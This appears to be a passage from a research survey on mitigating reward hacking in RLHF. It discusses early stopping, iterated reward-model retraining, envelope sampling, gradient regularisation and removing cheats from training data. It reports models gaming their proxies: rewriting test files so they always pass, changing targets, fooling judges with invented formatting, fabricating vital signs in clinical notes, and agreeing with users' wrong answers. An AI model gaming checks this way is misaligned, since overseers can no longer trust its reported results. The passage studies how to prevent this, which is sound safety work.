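A higher rate of hacking before training did not always mean an earlier onset. Sampling more responses per prompt could bring the onset forward, probably because a rare exploit is then more likely to appear. If 1% of responses to a prompt are hacks, the chance of sampling at least one is 15% with 16 samples and 47% with 64. Starting with the easiest problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the hard problems then come together at the end, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks.

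They then used the simulator to choose four new orders for the same problems. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy without hacking, measured before the onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. A step limit is therefore of little use unless the number of samples and the order of the problems stay the same.

The predicted onset is the latest sensible time to stop, since true reward may peak long before half of the responses are hacks. The forecast also requires a reliable detector for the exploit. Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes in advance and used small models, so their results do not show whether a simulator could predict the onset of an exploit that nobody has noticed.

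### Exploits present from the start

Early stopping doesn't help if the policy already exploits the proxy before training and every step makes the exploit more common. With Wahi's proxy B, the best time to stop is step 0. Such cases may not be rare, since Liu, Mou and colleagues found more than half of the known loopholes just by sampling from their starting model.

Stopping early can preserve errors that further training would remove. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment, it would have preserved the planted errors that worked on only one problem.

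One check before training is to compare the proxy's scores with trusted ratings of the reference policy's responses. This would expose proxy B, whose scores are negatively correlated with the ratings, but a small sample could miss a rarer exploit.

### Keeping the evaluation separate

A trusted evaluation becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint, because the choice favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will overstate the true quality by about 3.7 points on average. Wahi therefore recommends keeping a final set of test cases that is not used for training or for deciding when to stop.

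New test cases do not help if the same flawed judge scores them. In a system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge favoured, but a separate check showed that the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed. The judge would probably have shown the same false improvement on new cases. Conversely, a second judge that sees only the old cases may miss answers that the model has memorised.

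Wahi also describes test items with deliberately inappropriate reference answers, which a system reasoning normally about the task would not give. If the system gives one, it may have gained access to the hidden answers, and the developer should pause and investigate. A match can also come from coincidence or a badly written item, and these items would not detect an exploit that does not involve the hidden answers.

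## Improving the proxy compared with weakening the optimiser

Limiting optimisation leaves the proxy's errors in place. The main alternative is to correct those errors, or steer training away from them, and then optimise as hard as before. These methods all need something that a plain limit does not, such as new labels or a way to detect cheating.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

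To keep the reward model reliable as the policy moves, a developer can pause training, have labellers compare the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If k equal rounds cover the distance d, each with a new reward model, each round gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)). The total is

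R = d(a − b ln d) + b × d × ln k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. Without retraining, true reward peaks at about 55 nats (d ≈ 7.4), with a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations. Splitting the same distance into four rounds, with retraining between them, adds 0.2 × 7.4 × ln 4, or about 2.1 standard deviations.

The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. The second assumption fits their runs, in which d grew steadily. But the formula cannot hold for very many short rounds. With 100 rounds it gives an extra 6.8 standard deviations, although each round would cover only about 0.005 nats, where the fitted curve is unreliable. Retraining also leaves a unchanged, so it does not recover the gain that selection loses to ordinary noise in the scores.

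In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, though most of the improvement had come by the third round and some overoptimisation remained. Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did best. Those trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than the first round's model, so the benefit did not come only from more data.

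Restarting from the reference policy in every round gave the best results. Training that continued from the previous round's policy could not undo earlier overoptimisation, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, so it does not describe the version that worked best. Wolf and colleagues also ran rounds long enough for the policy to overoptimise within each one, which shorter rounds might have avoided.

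Updating the reward model continuously can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model and updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. They chose the pairs of responses on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most about which was better. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. Earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches despite fresh labels, and the team prevented this collapse by adding a small positive amount to every training signal. A simulated labeller both supplied the comparisons and judged the final policies, so the results would not reveal errors in the labeller.

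All of these methods need trusted labels on the current policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead describes retraining the reward model on existing labels, with more weight on comparisons between responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. This avoids new labelling, but it cannot supply information about responses that nobody compared. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that improves itself during training using the current policy's responses. Without an outside check, such a method may be unable to detect errors already in its own scores.

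### Choosing which outputs to label

If a developer can collect only a few trusted labels, the choice of which outputs to label matters. A random sample from the reference policy would probably miss rare outputs that the judge greatly overrates, and training would then make those outputs common.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling to find such errors before the main optimisation:

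1. Train a trial policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw outputs from the trial policy, and keep each with a probability that is higher for outputs the trial policy seldom produces.
3. Have experts label the outputs that remain, and correct the judge.
4. Return to the reference policy and train it against the corrected judge.

The second step approximates a distribution called the envelope. For each output, it takes the highest probability that any policy would give it after training on a reward function close to the judge, then rescales these values to add up to 1. The reason for this choice is a bound on how far the final policy falls short of one trained on the true reward with the same KL penalty:

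shortfall ≤ coverage × error / (2β).

The error is the variance of the corrected judge's mistakes across the distribution that supplies the labelled outputs. Coverage is the largest density ratio between any policy training might produce and that distribution. If a bad answer has a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy and training could raise it to 90%, coverage is at least 900 for labels drawn from the reference policy. For a question with two possible answers, coverage is at most 2 for labels drawn from the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues proved that the envelope has the lowest worst-case coverage of any distribution.

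They tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for the expert. For each method, the team labelled just eight notes and had a language model rewrite the judge's rubric based on those labels. The table shows the results after 128 training updates.

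| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with notes from the reference policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model. The effect was clearer in a second experiment, where a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate was 3.1% before optimisation and 37.7% after optimisation against the uncorrected judge. When the judge was corrected with 256 labels from the reference policy, the error rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% when the 256 labels came from the envelope.

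In both experiments, labelling the trial policy's outputs without the reweighting also worked. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting a policy exploit the judge, labelling what it finds and then starting again. This is much like one round of Wolf and colleagues' procedure with a restart. The reweighting helps when the judge overrates several rare outputs by different amounts, or when it underrates ordinary outputs, which the trial policy would avoid.

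Besides expert labels, the method needs an estimate of how far the judge might be from the true reward. Its guarantee assumes that the true reward is within that distance of the judge, which developers usually cannot verify.

### Steering away from sharp peaks

Gradient regularisation needs no new labels, but it assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. So if the proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. For example, if the true rewards differ by at most 0.1, labellers would prefer the better response at most 52% of the time, whereas a proxy gap of 3 implies that they would prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. A narrow peak in the proxy is therefore more likely to be an error than a broad one of the same height.

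Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discourage training from climbing such peaks by penalising the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply average proxy reward changes with the policy's parameters. If a peak is ten times narrower but equally high, its sides are ten times steeper and the penalty on them is 100 times larger. To apply the penalty, the software:

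1. computes the gradient at the current parameters;
2. moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again, using the same responses;
3. divides the difference between the two gradients by the size of the move, which estimates how the steepness is changing;
4. adjusts the ordinary update to favour less steep regions, with a coefficient that sets how strongly.

In one experiment this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

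The table compares the penalty with a KL penalty and with no penalty. The first row gives the trained model's win rate against reference responses, and the other rows give its accuracy on GSM8K.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3 billion parameters | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics checked by rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
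| Mathematics checked by rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics scored by a judge model, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics scored by a judge model, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gains were largest with the judge model. Without the penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags, even though it was given the correct answer. The gradient also grew when this hacking began, so its growth might serve as a warning.

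The team also tested resets of the reference policy on summarisation. They argue that resets reduce the gradient indirectly, because the gradient shrinks late in each stage. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% with a fixed KL penalty to 78.1%, but made almost no difference to one of the four models tested. Weakening the KL penalty by using a smaller β did not achieve the same improvement, although in theory it leads to the same final policy as a series of resets.

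The argument is weaker for text than for the continuous actions that the proofs assume. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so true reward can have sharp peaks too. The method also does not protect against a broad region that the proxy overrates, such as long answers in general, and could even favour it. Developers still have to choose the penalty's strength. In the instruction-following experiments, Ackermann and colleagues searched for each method's best setting separately at each model size.

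### Removing the cheating itself

Developers who know what an exploit looks like can act on it directly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and may edit both. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic solves the original problem. The model can therefore cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

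The team first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems, whereas the same model did not learn to cheat if it skipped the imitation stage. The team then tried several remedies on this model:

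- **Removing the cheats from the imitation data.** Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the share of problems solved rose to about 78%, the highest of any condition.
- **Penalising tampering.** A detected cheat earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. Cheating fell below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the share of problems solved continued to improve.
- **Prompting the model not to cheat.** Cheating fell quickly, but so did real performance, to about 40% with a mild instruction and to zero with a strict one.
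- **Inoculation prompting.** The team told the model during training to use the loophole and removed this instruction for testing. Cheating almost disappeared in testing, but real performance dropped early in training and recovered only partly.

Removing the cheats improved the reference policy, so reinforcement learning rarely came across an exploit to reinforce. It did not fix the test or restrict the optimiser. The filter may not be enough for every model, because two of the eight the team tested learned to cheat without any imitation data. It also needs an exact check of true reward, though only once, on a fixed set of examples.

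The penalty needs a detector that works on every response during training. A simple file comparison was enough here, because every cheat changed something the model should have left alone. A partial penalty does not always remove the incentive to cheat. If a cheat still receives a reward of 0.75, its average reward is higher than that of an honest attempt at any problem the model solves less than 75% of the time. The model trained with penalties also cheated less on other coding tasks, where cheating mostly meant hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on one benchmark, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15%.

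### Why each approach needs the other

Optimisation against a better proxy still needs limits. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' bound, the shortfall is inversely proportional to the KL penalty β, so halving β doubles the shortfall from any error that remains in the corrected judge, and may also worsen coverage. Reweighting old comparisons works only while the policy still produces responses similar to the old ones. Wolf and colleagues' restarts likewise return the policy to behaviour that is not yet distorted.

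Limits on optimisation also work better when the proxy is improved, since a more accurate reward model lets the developer optimise further before true reward falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches by optimising cautiously against several reward models together. Adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance.

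Sometimes a developer can use only one approach. If the true results of a decision take years to appear, nobody can label them in time to correct the proxy. The developer can still keep the system close to ordinary, acceptable behaviour, and Taylor's bound applies without labels on true reward. But if the reference policy already exploits the proxy often, the developer has to repair the proxy or change the reference policy. Both approaches may fail for scientific plans beyond human ability, because people cannot label such plans reliably and the reference policy almost never produces a good one.
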